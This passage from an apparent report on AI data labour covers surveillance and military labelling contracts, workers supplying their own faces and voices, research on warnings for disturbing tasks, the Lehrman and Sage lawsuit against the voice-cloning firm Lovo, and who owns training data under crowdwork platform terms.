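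The Bureau's reporters found these tasks through tips and instructional videos that workers post online to help one another. *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024) explains that the screens in those posts showed which company had commissioned each task. One task offered $0.50 for five photographs of the worker's own face and asked for people of African, Latin American or Asian heritage, on whom facial recognition generally works less well. Another asked workers to draw boxes around the bodies in a security-camera picture of a girls' dance class. *How your data ends up in AI training sets* (2024) describes a third, which showed a man walking past a Moscow street camera and asked workers whether he was running, riding a bike or doing something else.

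The workers were in India, Turkey, Pakistan, Bangladesh and elsewhere, and the task pages explained little about the purpose of the work. A worker in India, whom the Bureau calls Santosh, was concerned to learn that his tasks for NTechLab might have contributed to political surveillance. He had seen the buyer's name, but few people outside Russia would recognise it.

The European Union sanctioned both companies in July 2023 for their part in repressing protesters. The evidence that Toloka kept working for them afterwards is weaker. It consists mainly of two recordings of one task, uploaded that September, and a screenshot of a Tevian task from December that may be older. One of the recordings shows news headlines from 4 September.

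Toloka replied that the two companies had a contract with its Russian subsidiary, and that its EU, Swiss and American entities had never served them or received money from them. It said the volume of work was "immaterial" during the months when it was moving Russian clients to a separate platform, and that it does not cooperate with companies that use it for unethical purposes. But Yandex's Russian arm confirmed in March 2024 that it was still working with NTechLab. Toloka's answer matters for sanctions, but a contract with the Russian subsidiary gave the people labelling Moscow footage no more information about how their work would be used.

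The Russian human rights group OVD-Info counted at least 19 people whom police detained after the cameras identified them during gatherings in memory of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. NTechLab says its customers run the software independently. Nobody has connected a particular worker's label to an arrest, but training data improves a system generally, so one would not expect to find such a link even if the data had helped.

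Toloka also has a subsidiary, Mindrift, which advertises for "AI tutors". In GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype*, the journalists Kathryn Cleary and Marché Arends describe collecting 5,770 of its job postings, which they reduced to 144 distinct jobs. Most of the workers they spoke to had waited months for a first task. The reporters suspect that Mindrift posts so many advertisements partly to show clients how many people it can call on. They don't link Mindrift to surveillance work, but their findings point to a more basic gap in disclosure, since applicants may not learn whether there is any work.

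### Appen and the US military

Appen, founded in Sydney in 1996, sold recordings and transcripts for speech technology long before chatbots. *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (Pulitzer Center, 2026), another of the Bureau's investigations, uncovered contracts worth $17 million between Appen and US military agencies from 2005 to 2020. One subcontract, worth $145,000 (less than 1% of the total), was for work on the Rivet Joint, a plane that intercepts communications. The reporters could not establish whether the data went into the plane's software or had some other use, such as training its crew.

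Two other contracts involved the Somali language. One was for a database of telephone conversations with transcripts, used to build speech recognition, and the other for Air Force research on speech and audio technology. Sanctions made it difficult to pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. Ismail (a pseudonym) had left Somalia as a child and was living in Kakuma refugee camp when he began transcribing for Appen. The recordings included news reports and public meetings, in clips too short and disordered to follow. He did not know who the client was, and the platform hid even the project manager's name. He and his friends used to ask each other what the work was about.

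It is unknown whether Ismail's transcripts reached the military. There is good evidence for the contracts and for the workers' ignorance, but nobody has matched a worker's task to a contract. *Done Data Work?* (Kauffman, 2026) says the investigation revealed countless workers unknowingly working for the US military. The investigation's headline suggests this, but its text is more careful, and the evidence supports only the claim that workers "may have worked" for the military.

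Managers did not know much more. All nine former Appen managers the Bureau interviewed said the company closely guarded details of military projects. One, who had run teams of Somali workers, believed most of these projects were peaceful, but on one he felt "part of a war somewhere" and could not get further answers. Appen did not respond to the Bureau. When the reporters filed freedom of information requests with several US military units, one sent back 720 pages, all blacked out.

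### Workers' own faces and documents

Workers who supply photographs of themselves have more at stake than those who label photographs of strangers. On one of the platforms that Miceli and Posada studied, workers photographed themselves in set poses, or photographed relatives, including children, and entered each person's age and gender. These jobs paid a few dollars a file, while collecting information from websites paid a few cents. Workers liked the photo jobs because they paid the most, and the need for money outweighed worries about privacy.

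At the Argentine company, workers photographed their own and their relatives' identity cards, then altered some of the pictures to make fakes. The client, a large online retailer, wanted to train a system to detect forged documents. The company took more care than most platforms do, having workers sign a consent form and building a secure interface for the images. Some workers were still uneasy. Managers had to persuade them that nobody would misuse the cards, but, as one manager put it, "without revealing too much of the client's idea". The confidentiality agreement prevented the manager from giving the explanation that would have made this reassurance credible.

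These workers were not quite as uninformed as the ones Williams and Miceli describe. They also had to label each card as authentic or fake, so they could easily guess what the system was for.

More recent accounts from Kenya are similar. Oyange (2026), in *Just Send us Pictures of Your feet*, interviewed nine workers. One had been asked for photographs of his feet, another documented her child sleeping, and a third sold pictures of his face from several angles for cents. Oyange, a former content moderator who now campaigns for data workers' privacy, concluded that there was no real informed consent. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these requests are, but workers in Nairobi also told 7 News, in *Australia* (2025), that Appen had asked them for photographs of children. Appen replied that it requires informed consent for image projects, but did not say, when the programme asked,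 whether that consent was written or spoken.

### Designing a warning

Researchers have tried out forms of disclosure with the people concerned for only one fact, the risk of the work. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) studied disturbing jobs on crowdwork platforms, such as labelling hate speech or trying to make a chatbot produce violent content. They held separate one-hour sessions with 15 people who design such tasks, 11 crowdworkers and 3 platform staff, so that workers could speak freely about those with power over them. Participants described their own experience and an ideal warning, then criticised mock-ups. Some mock-ups gave only a vague notice, while others included examples and a severity scale. Workers' choices ranged from no way to opt out to filters for particular subjects.

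Workers generally wanted specific warnings. Many task designers worried that such warnings would drive people away, and one expected most workers to switch on any filter for sensitive tasks. Workers had more mixed views on filters, and several disliked them because a filter might make them miss jobs. They preferred to decide from the warning on each task. The designers' fear is plausible, but the study could not test it because it did not compare sign-ups for the same task with and without a warning.

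The participants also disagreed about what "sensitive" meant. One designer took it to mean private information about workers, while another thought of topics such as cyberbullying that upset only some people. A task that its designer apparently considered harmless had upset one worker. Describing a task's content therefore seems safer than just labeling it "sensitive". A platform executive suggested also telling workers the odds of seeing a certain kind of material, such as 1 in 100.

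Because warnings can fail, it also matters whether workers can stop partway through a task. One worker found part of a task distressing but felt they had to finish it. Others wanted to be able to leave without a penalty and be paid for the part they had done, which some designers thought reasonable. All participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU, and the sample probably underrepresents people who quit this work because it harmed them.

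### Which secrets are justified

Appen says its agreements with clients limit what it can tell workers about a project. Competition between developers is a good reason to withhold a buyer's name and sometimes the details of an unreleased product. It is a weaker reason to withhold the general use, because a vendor could disclose that a dataset is for police or military speech recognition without identifying the customer. Commercial confidentiality is no reason to hide the risks. A vendor can warn workers about graphic violence, or tell them that a buyer may resell their recordings, without revealing trade secrets or the buyer's name.

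Security can justify withholding more from an open crowd of workers, including the buyer and the exact use of their work. An armed force may need to conceal which aircraft or operation a dataset serves, and an opponent who knew could deliberately submit bad labels. But a vendor could ask everyone at sign-up whether they accept military work, without linking the question to a particular task. If even that would reveal too much, the military could have staff with security clearance do the labelling.

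Another argument for secrecy is that workers who know the purpose of a task will give biased answers, and in some tasks they might. Miceli and Posada describe workers comparing a search engine's results with a competitor's. A worker who knew which results were the client's might favour them, so it makes sense to hide that detail during the task, and the buyer could reveal it afterwards. For many other tasks, knowing the purpose probably helps, as the police-car example suggests. Workers at the Argentine company said that knowing more about clients and their products would help them do better work. This was their opinion, not a measured effect, but the claim that knowledge causes bias also needs evidence. In any case, the risk of bias does not justify secrecy about resale or about risks to workers.

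If honest warnings would reduce the number of volunteers, as some fear, that is a reason to disclose, because it means some people now accept tasks they would refuse if they knew what was in them.

### Consent to an unknown use

A vendor may be unable to tell workers how buyers will use their data because it doesn't know. Appen told 7 News that it deletes all data after delivery because the copyright belongs to the customer alone. The programme concluded that nobody could say where the images ended up or whether someone might resell them. Appen also says it won't share contributors' data with third parties "without lawful basis or consent", but the word "or" allows sharing without consent wherever the law provides another basis. The problem is greater for ready-made datasets, which Appen has long kept in a catalogue and sold to software companies, because the eventual buyer may not even exist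 when a worker records sentences for one.

Although people cannot give informed consent to a specific use that no one has thought of, they can consent to a range of uses if they know how wide it is. A vendor could truthfully tell workers that it may sell a recording to anyone, including armed forces, and will not know what buyers do with it. Some workers would accept those terms and others would not. Not knowing how the data will be used is therefore a poor excuse for telling workers nothing, because the vendor could disclose that it does not know. It could also narrow the range by selling the data only under contracts that forbid certain uses, such as surveillance.

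Few people think a steelworker's job is wrong because the worker doesn't know whether a sheet of steel will become part of a car or a tank. The comparison works fairly well for someone drawing boxes around buildings, provided they know, as any steelworker does, that military use is possible. A plain statement of the possible uses may therefore be enough for labelling work. The comparison works badly for faces, because a photograph goes on identifying the person in it after the job is over, and a child whose parent sells the picture has agreed to nothing. Workers who supply faces, voices or documents also need limits on what buyers may do with them.

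Telling workers how their work will be used is of little use if they can't afford to refuse it. The Venezuelan workers in Miceli and Posada's study earned about $20 a week on average, at a time when workers put the national minimum wage at around $1 a month. One worker with diabetes paid for her insulin with this income and could not risk looking for work outside during the pandemic. Another said the platform offered so few tasks in Venezuela that she had to take what she got. Moderators at Appen's office in Cavite can ask to move to another project, but Fairwork found that many still felt they had little real choice.

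Workers' need for money does not make every agreement worthless, since their alternatives may be worse. But it undermines a company's claim that workers must be comfortable with a task because they accepted it. Higher pay for disturbing work would be fairer, but one task designer told Qian and colleagues that it could also attract people who should avoid such work. The platform executive made the more promising suggestion of letting workers replace one harmful question with five harmless ones for the same money. Workers could then refuse harmful questions without losing income, provided that the platform had enough harmless work to offer.

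### Workers who are content with the bargain

Many data workers are satisfied with the job. Everyone Miceli and Posada interviewed at the Argentine company was satisfied, although it paid only the minimum wage, about $1.70 an hour. One woman, whose mother had lost her cleaning job, said she now had a desk and a future and felt appreciated. The four Uber contractors Bitter interviewed said they earned more per hour than in similar previous jobs. American data workers value the flexibility and accessibility of the work, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report that is otherwise highly critical of the industry.

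Some are also relaxed about what they see. One crowdworker told Qian and colleagues that explicit content was almost impossible to avoid and that a general notice at sign-up was acceptable, though they wanted firm protection from racist material. It would be patronising to assume that such workers misunderstand their own interests, but they are mostly satisfied with the pay, hours or status of the job, and a person can be happy with all three and still object to a use they never heard about. Ismail thought that Appen paid well at the time, but he also said that when you work on something, it is good to understand what it entails.

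## How voice recordings are bought and reused

Companies can use an hour of recorded speech to help software transcribe phone calls or to build a product that reads any text aloud in the speaker's voice. The recording session is much the same for both, so workers can't tell which product they are helping to make unless they know the buyer's purpose. Two voice actors in New York learned by accident how their recordings had been used, three years after the second of them had finished the job. Their lawsuit against the AI company Lovo gives an unusually detailed account of what can happen to a commissioned recording.

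### How buyers collect speech

The simplest method is scripted reading, in which the buyer sends a text and the worker reads it aloud. The buyer already has the words, so there is no need to pay for transcription. *Multilingual Voice Recording Project*, an advertisement on the freelance marketplace Freelancer, asked for scripted conversations to improve speech recognition in call centres, including those of financial and healthcare companies. Speakers had to switch between two languages within a single turn, as bilingual callers do, and still sound natural. Sounding natural is hard with a script, because people reading aloud hesitate and interrupt each other less than people in ordinary conversation.

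Babel Audio sells speech data that it records from real conversations. It pairs anonymous strangers, who vent, confess and role-play for pay starting at $17 an hour, according to Lapowsky's Bloomberg report, *A look at Babel Audio*. Each conversation lasts 15 minutes and the two speakers choose the topic together, according to Twine's job advertisement *Babel Audio*. Another advertisement on Twine lists more than 400,000 contributors. The company describes its customers only as "leading technology companies", so contributors might not learn who will receive their recordings.

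Some companies buy recordings of phone calls. PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product* mentions an 18-year-old welding apprentice in Chicago who sold his calls to the platform Neon Mobile for $0.50 a minute. Calls are useful because people talk to friends and relatives as they normally would. But the person selling a call cannot consent on behalf of the other speaker.

Buyers usually store other information with the sound. This may include a transcript, a code for each speaker, the start and end time of each turn, and notes on language, accent and equipment. Producing this information is often a separate paid job, like the millisecond timing that a former tutor described to Dzieza. Buyers use the information to balance a collection. The call-centre project, for instance, had limited places for each locale, presumably so that no single accent would dominate. Speaker codes also let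 a company find everything one person recorded, which helps if that person asks for deletion or the company decides to copy the voice.

### From recordings to a copied voice

To train speech recognition, a developer feeds recordings to a model, compares the text it produces with the correct transcripts, and adjusts the model to reduce the errors. The recordings come from thousands of speakers, but users never hear their voices because the finished product only returns text.

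Speech generation reverses the task. The developer first converts each recording into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. The model learns to predict this chart from the written words, and another program turns the predicted charts into sound.

Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025), a brief by the voice actors' lawyers, describes two ways to make generated speech sound human. In one, a second model classifies speech as real or generated, and the first model keeps the features that the second misclassifies as real. This process may repeat millions of times. In the other, the developer adjusts the model to maximize the probability that it would generate the real recordings.

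To copy one voice, the developer can take a model trained on many speakers and train it further on recordings of a single person. This requires little speech from that person because the model has already been trained on the general patterns of speech. Tom Lee, Lovo's co-founder, has said that 50 sentences are enough to capture someone's tone, style and accent.

Selling a voice differs from selling labels because friends and clients recognise a voice at once, whereas nobody can recognise the person who drew a box around a stop sign. Clients can also use a copied voice instead of hiring the speaker again. Other data workers may help to automate their own skills too, as the linguist who ran out of questions did, but the resulting model isn't a substitute for that linguist in particular. Voice actors normally negotiate a price based on where and for how long the client will use a recording,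 and they can turn down clients they dislike. They lose both kinds of control when a company rents out a copy of their voice by subscription.

### How two actors found their voices for sale

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are a couple and both voice actors. Lehrman's work has appeared in television series such as *Blue Bloods*, and Sage's in a Marvel video game. Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) describes their allegations in deciding whether to dismiss their case against Lovo. At that stage a court must presume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the opinion is not a finding that the events it describes happened.

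On 29 October 2019 a Fiverr user called "tomlsg" offered Sage a job. The actors allege that this was Tom Lee, although Sage didn't know it then. She asked what the recordings were for. The buyer replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, that only people inside the company would hear them, and that they would "not require rights of any sort". She asked again whether anyone would broadcast them, received the same answer, and then delivered the recordings.

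Sage's fee is $400 in the opinion but $800 in BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward*. The actors' lawyers also say $400, so the lower figure is more likely to be right.

Lehrman's buyer, who appeared in May 2020 as "User25199087", said the recordings were for internal, academic research. Lovo's lawyers later identified the buyer as a Lovo employee. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would be used only for that project, and asked whether the buyer might repurpose them in a different order. The buyer gave him the assurances he wanted. Lehrman delivered 104 recordings and received $1,200, or about $11.50 each. His question about reordering came close to describing what a speech generator does with a person's recorded sounds, but he says he did not know what speech synthesis was.

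In July 2023 the couple were driving and listening to *Deadline Strike Talk*, a podcast about the Hollywood strikes. The presenters asked an AI chatbot how AI would affect jobs in the industry, and it answered in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. "We needed to pull the car over," he told the BBC. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had cooperated on the podcast, confirmed that the voice came from a paid Lovo subscription.

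The couple then searched Lovo's website and found Lehrman's voice offered to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had used Kyle Snow in advertisements and tutorials, and the actors allege that it was the software's default voice from 2021 to September 2023. In spring 2020, months after Sage's job, Lovo had played her original recording alongside its copy of her voice in a pitch to investors, then posted the presentation on YouTube.

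When the actors' lawyers wrote to Lovo in August 2023, the company replied that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings, but that its use was "fully permissioned". This reply is the best evidence in the case because it leaves little doubt about where the voices came from. Lovo also said that neither voice was popular, that sales were negligible and that it had removed both. The actors dispute all of this. They estimate that customers may have used Lehrman's copied voice in hundreds of thousands of projects, but only Lovo's records could confirm that figure.

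### What the judge allowed and dismissed

The actors sued in May 2024, proposing to represent everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission or proper payment. On 10 July 2025, Judge Oetken let part of the case continue.

| Claim | Decision in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues |
| New York right to control commercial use of one's voice | Continues |
| New York consumer protection law | Continues |
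| Copyright: playing Sage's original recording in promotions | Continues |
| Copyright: using the recordings to train the AI | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
| Copyright: speech generated by the copied voices | Dismissed |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed |
| Fraud and other common-law claims | Dismissed |

Lovo argued that the Fiverr messages were not a valid contract. New York requires a signed document for agreements that cannot be completed within a year, and the limits on use had no end date. Judge Oetken accepted that this rule applied but found that chat messages could satisfy it. The Fiverr messages described the recordings, the price and the restrictions, and a username can serve as a signature if the person using it intends to be bound.

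Judge Oetken also looked at Fiverr's terms of service from 2019 and 2020. One paragraph gave buyers all intellectual property rights once they had paid. The next gave buyers of voice-overs only "basic rights" to use the work for any purpose except commercials and similar broadcasts. Buyers who wanted to promote a product had to pay extra, and Lovo conceded that it hadn't. Oetken thought it plausible that the voice-over rules replaced the general one and that the actors had therefore kept their copyright.

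Those terms alone might not have been enough to support the actors' claim over AI training. Training an AI on a recording is not the same as using it in a commercial, and Lovo argued that the basic licence covered training. The judge responded that the messages had plausibly narrowed the licence to academic research for Lehrman and test scripts for Sage. A seller who delivered the same recordings without asking any questions would have had a weaker case.

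New York's Civil Rights Law forbids the use of a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law must exclude digital replicas of living people, because the state had added a rule about replicas of dead people in 2021. Judge Oetken rejected this argument because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as someone's portrait, so legislators had no need to mention living people again.

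Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late, since the law allows only one year from first publication. The judge let the claim continue because a new publication restarts that period, and Lovo's software kept producing new speech in the same voices. He also rejected the idea that giving the voices invented names protected Lovo, which had advertised its voices as "practically indistinguishable" from real ones.

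This was the actors' most important win, but it probably offers little to most people who sell speech data, because someone has to recognise the voice. A person who recorded conversations for a speech recognition system, along with thousands of others, would struggle to show that the product used their voice in this sense.

Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights to everything they generated. If using the voices broke New York law, subscribers could be liable too, and would have bought something worth less than Lovo said. Judge Oetken allowed the actors to bring consumer protection claims over this promise, as competitors who had lost customers. They could not bring such claims over the promises in the Fiverr messages, because they were selling to Lovo, not buying from it as consumers.

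**Trademark and false advertising.** A trademark identifies the source of a product. Oetken accepted that a voice could sometimes do this, even if the speaker is not a celebrity, but these actors' voices were mainly the service they sold. He compared the case to one about a baseball calendar, in which photographs of Babe Ruth were part of the contents and did not indicate who had made the calendar. He also worried that the actors' theory would let them sue a newcomer who happened to sound like them. The false advertising claim failed partly because Lovo had openly described the voices as clones.

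American copyright law treats a recording differently from the voice in it. Sage could continue her claim over the original recording that Lovo played to investors, because that was a copy. The claim over speech from the cloned voices failed because copyright in a recording does not cover a new recording that imitates it, however closely.

Judge Oetken dismissed the training claim because the complaint did not explain, even in general terms, what training is or how it works. He gave the actors another chance to make the claim but did not let it move forward, contrary to the BBC's report. He did not decide whether training on the recordings was legal.

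The fraud claim failed despite the specific assurances, because New York usually treats a promise that the other party never meant to keep as a matter for contract law. Fraud damages also cover only what the victim lost out of pocket, and Lovo had paid the agreed fees. The judge dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition mainly because the Civil Rights Law takes their place.

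### The argument about training, and the bankruptcy

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025. This time they alleged that Lovo had converted all their recordings into spectrograms and copied them hundreds of thousands of times or more during training. They also said that Lovo had built a separate neural network for each of their voices.

Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) replied that this was speculation based on two blog posts about AI in general. The company argued that even if it were true, making a spectrogram cannot infringe the copyright in a sound recording, because a spectrogram is a chart and contains no sounds. Pollock Cohen compared the conversion to turning an analogue recording into a digital one. The comparison is imperfect because a typical spectrogram discards some of the original signal. But Lovo's argument seems too convenient,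 since these charts are meant to keep enough information to produce convincing speech.

Lovo also claimed fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It said that training could not harm the market for the recordings, since by the actors' own account they were made for internal use and had no market. The actors answered that subscribers were using the copied voices instead of hiring them. This argument describes the harm persuasively but fits copyright law less well, because the legal test concerns the market for the recordings and the actors' main loss is future work.

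A hearing on Lovo's motion was due on 16 June 2026, but on 27 May the company filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, according to Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken paused the case the next day and called off all deadlines until further order, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026). Each side had been due to finish gathering evidence by 20 January, according to an earlier post on the same site, but no court had ruled on the facts.

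Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities figure presumably excludes anything Lovo might owe the voice actors suing it. Lovo had said it trained its software on thousands of voices. If 1,000 of those speakers had valid claims and shared all the stated assets, each would get about $245 before any legal costs.

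Lehrman and Sage had messages and terms of service to rely on, but other suits concern voices that the defendants had not commissioned. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that book narrators and others are suing Google and Meta over the alleged use of such voices, and that both companies want judges to dismiss the suits.

### Newer ways to sell a voice

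Companies now advertise openly for speech to train AI, which is better than buying it anonymously under a false pretext. In March 2026, the American delivery company DoorDash launched an app that pays couriers to record conversations in several languages, film household chores, and scan shops and other businesses. DoorDash has 8 million couriers in the United States. Uber and Instacart have made similar moves, according to PYMNTS.

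| Channel | What the speaker provides | Pay | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovo's purchases on Fiverr | Scripted recordings | $400 and $1,200, paid once | Internal tests and academic research |
| Babel Audio | Conversation with a stranger | From $17 an hour | Datasets for unnamed technology companies |
| Neon | Recorded phone calls | $0.50 a minute | AI training |
| DoorDash's app | Multilingual conversations, among other tasks | Varies by task | AI and robotics training |
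| Licence for a copied voice | About a day of recording | Commission on each use | Speech in AI apps |

Neon's rate comes to $30 for an hour of calls, nearly twice Babel Audio's starting rate. Independent sellers may ask for more. On Freelancer, three bidders for a job recording English conversations asked for an average of $52 an hour. But bidders may not get what they ask for, and one of the three offered a team, so the people speaking might have received much less.

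"AI training" can be an accurate description of a recording's purpose and still cover anything from call-centre transcription to a commercial copy of the speaker's voice. Contributors often grant irrevocable licences, which let a company reuse a voice or a recording of someone's movements indefinitely. MIT Technology Review interviewed workers whose recordings were going to robotics firms. According to PYMNTS's summary, they did not know how the company they recorded for would store or share their data. Speakers who sign the same kind of licence have no more control over their voice recordings than these workers have over theirs.

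Hourly pay seems reasonable for recordings used to train speech recognition, because each speaker contributes a tiny part of a large dataset and nobody could work out how much of the product's revenue came from that part. Hourly pay makes much less sense for a cloned voice, because software can count how often customers use it.

The voice actor Victoria Lynn Carroll has a licence that works this way. She spent about a day recording for each of two AI copies of her voice, and she earns a commission whenever someone uses an app that speaks with one of them. She told Royle (2026), in *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice*, that the two copies bring in over $4,500 a month. At that rate, she would earn as much in 11 days as Lovo paid Lehrman and Sage together.

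Carroll's income is weak evidence of what an ordinary licence pays, because she is one person and has ten years of full-time experience in voice-over and acting. She consented to the copying, but under some pressure from the technology she was helping to improve. She had long worried about training her own replacement, but her other work had already declined, and she decided that AI voices would spread whether or not she took part.

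She thinks of the money as a pension that could last for decades, but that would require customers to keep choosing her voice and the company to keep paying. Lovo said it had more than two million customers in January 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy a little over three years later.

### Withdrawing a voice after training

A speaker who changes their mind can ask a company to delete the recordings, stop offering the copied voice, or remove the recordings' influence from a model trained on many people's voices. The first two are technically easy. If Lovo built a separate network for each actor, as the actors allege, it could delete those networks without affecting its other voices.

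Removing the recordings' influence from a shared model is much harder. Training on one person's speech makes small changes throughout the model, mixed with the changes from everyone else's, so an engineer can't isolate and delete them. The reliable method is to retrain the model without those recordings, which a company is unlikely to do for a large model at the request of someone it paid $17.

Deleting the recordings is still worthwhile. The actors allege that Lovo reprocessed their original files whenever it updated its software. If companies generally do this, early deletion would keep a voice out of later versions but would not remove it from the current one.

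Speakers may have no right to have their recordings deleted, because an irrevocable licence lets the buyer refuse. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has done what it promised. Micro1, which buys recordings of human movement for robotics, declined to say whether it honours deletion requests. Lovo said in 2023 that it had removed the voices "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", but the actors behind them allege that both remained available.

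A speaker has more power before the recording than after it. They could ask for a licence that expires, a ban on copying their voice and deletion of the files by a set date. A well-known actor might get such terms, but someone answering an advertisement alongside 400,000 others probably would not. No contract with the AI company would let a speaker withdraw what its customers have already made, such as the podcast episode in which a chatbot discussed the future of Hollywood in Lehrman's voice.

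## Who owns the work under platform terms

Few people who write training data can bargain over who will own it. Workers on Mechanical Turk accepted its terms by registering. Mercor gives every contractor the same agreements and won't remove or change clauses. On its legal help page, the company says it does this for fairness and consistency.

Without such a contract, the worker would often own the work. In the United States, copyright normally belongs to the author, as the lawyer Mitchell explained in *Work Made for Hire … or Not* (2020). A buyer who pays a contractor does not automatically acquire it. The legal publisher Nolo warns businesses in *How to Protect Your Intellectual Property Rights in Works Created By Contractors* that they may not own the creative work they have paid for.

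### How rights change hands

An assignment transfers ownership, so a worker who has assigned an answer needs the new owner's permission to publish it. A licence lets someone else use the answer while the worker keeps ownership. If the licence is non-exclusive, the worker can license the same answer to other people. If it allows sublicensing, the buyer can let others use the answer without asking the worker.

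Work made for hire is an American rule under which the employer or buyer counts as the author from the start. It applies automatically to what employees write as part of their jobs. For contractors, the Copyright Act requires a signed agreement, and the work must belong to one of nine categories, such as translations, tests and contributions to collective works. A worker's model answer about tenancy law doesn't obviously belong to any of them. A buyer could argue that a question written to evaluate a chatbot is a "test", but Congress didn't have such questions in mind when it wrote the list in 1976.

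Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* made everything a worker produced a work made for hire for the requester. If that failed, the worker assigned the rights to the requester instead. California's Labor Code treats people who sign a work-made-for-hire agreement for a commissioned work as employees for workers' compensation, but Mechanical Turk workers had to agree that they were not eligible for it. Whether accepting a website's terms counts as signing is open to argument.

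Workers on Mechanical Turk also waived their moral rights, which in many countries let an author insist on credit or object to a distorted version of the work. American law gives these rights mainly to visual artists, so an American who writes chatbot answers loses little by waiving them. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, notes that European authors have stronger protection, which may limit how Fiverr can alter sellers' work, regardless of its terms.

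Most terms also include a warranty, a promise that the worker has the right to give the material. Someone who pastes a textbook paragraph into a model answer breaks that promise, even if they meant no harm. An indemnity adds a promise to cover the other party's losses. Mechanical Turk workers had to pay Amazon's costs, including reasonable legal fees, if their work led to a claim of infringement. Fiverr's users are responsible for infringing material they upload, according to ConductAtlas' *User Content Ownership and Seller Warranties*.

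A worker who secretly generates answers with a chatbot may have no copyright to transfer, because the US Copyright Office does not register material that has no human author. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid workers from using bots or other people's materials unless an administrator requires it. This rule protects the buyer's ownership as well as the quality of the answers.

### The platforms' terms compared

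The available terms differ in age. Mechanical Turk's agreement is undated, but it appears under a notice about the site's closure to new customers in July 2026. Upwork's current terms are dated 20 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service*, but the ownership rule below comes from accounts of earlier versions. The Fiverr terms are the ones Judge Oetken examined in the Lovo case.

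| Platform and date of terms | Who owns the work | When ownership passes | Platform's own AI training | Can the worker opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, undated | The buyer | As soon as the worker does the task | Amazon may use tasks and finished work | The agreement offers no way to |
| Upwork, 2019 and 2023 for ownership, 2026 for AI | The client, except for the freelancer's existing tools | On full payment | On by default | Yes, for later material |
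| Fiverr, 2019 and 2020 | The buyer, although voice-over buyers got only "basic rights" | On payment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Mercor, undated help page | The contractor signs an "inventions assignment agreement" | Set by that agreement | An older policy allowed training on interviews | Uncertain |

The timing of the transfer matters most when a buyer refuses to pay. Goran V, answering Yulianto B (2019) on Upwork's forum, quoted a rule that work becomes the client's property when the freelancer receives full payment. Terms.Law's *Upwork's Terms* (2023) describes the same rule. A freelancer whose client disappears without paying therefore still owns the work and can sell it to someone else. Under the exception for existing tools, a programmer who uses their own code library on a job keeps it.

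On Mechanical Turk, the requester owned the work before deciding whether to pay for it. If the requester rejected the work, the worker received nothing, and the agreement had no clause returning the rights to the worker. A dishonest requester could therefore reject good labels and use them anyway. The agreement forbade rejecting work without good cause, but Amazon accepted no responsibility for settling disputes.

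*Taking A HIT* (2016), a study of 437 comments that workers posted about the agreement, identified rejection as a major risk. Workers complained of unclear instructions and technical errors as well as malicious requesters. They protected themselves by avoiding new requesters and warning one another about bad ones. The comments are good evidence of how unfair rejections happen but not of how often, because people with a grievance are more likely to comment.

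Researchers on Prolific can also reject answers and withhold payment, although the platform mediates disputes, according to Terms.Law.

### Rights in a label or a choice

An assignment can transfer only rights that exist, and the simplest data work may not create any. In *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that copyright requires at least a little creativity and does not protect facts, however much effort someone put into collecting them. A worker who clicks "Answer B is better" has used judgment but written nothing, so copyright almost certainly does not protect the click. It probably does not protect a box drawn around a stop sign either, since careful workers would draw nearly the same box.

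If the worker adds three paragraphs explaining the choice, copyright protects those paragraphs like any other text. It also protects the wording of a long rubric, but not the idea that a good answer about an unresponsive neighbour should mention CPR.

A vendor might own rights in a collection of a million comparisons even if no one owns any single comparison. American law protects a creative selection or arrangement of data, and EU law gives a database right to whoever invested substantially in obtaining the contents. The EU right is of limited use here because the EU's top court does not count money spent on creating the data, and most labels are made to order.

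Vendors can still control labels by contract. OpenTrain AI's *Terms of Service*, for example, define "content" to include labels and evaluations. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a stranger copied leaked preference comparisons, the vendor would probably have to rely on trade secret law, which protects only information that its owner has tried to keep secret. This gives vendors another reason to require strict confidentiality agreements.

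If a buyer uses a worker's ratings without paying, the worker can demand payment but can't sue for infringement, because the worker has no copyright in the ratings.

### One answer under two contracts

Suppose a vendor pays a pharmacist $60 to write a 600-word explanation of why two common drugs are dangerous together. The vendor sells the explanation to one AI developer and, a year later, to another.

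If she assigned the answer, she can't stop the second sale or claim a share of the price. She also needs permission to put the text on her own website. If her confidentiality agreement allows it, she can write a new explanation, because copyright covers her wording and not the pharmacology. If the contract delayed the transfer until payment and the vendor never paid, she would still own the answer and could object to both sales.

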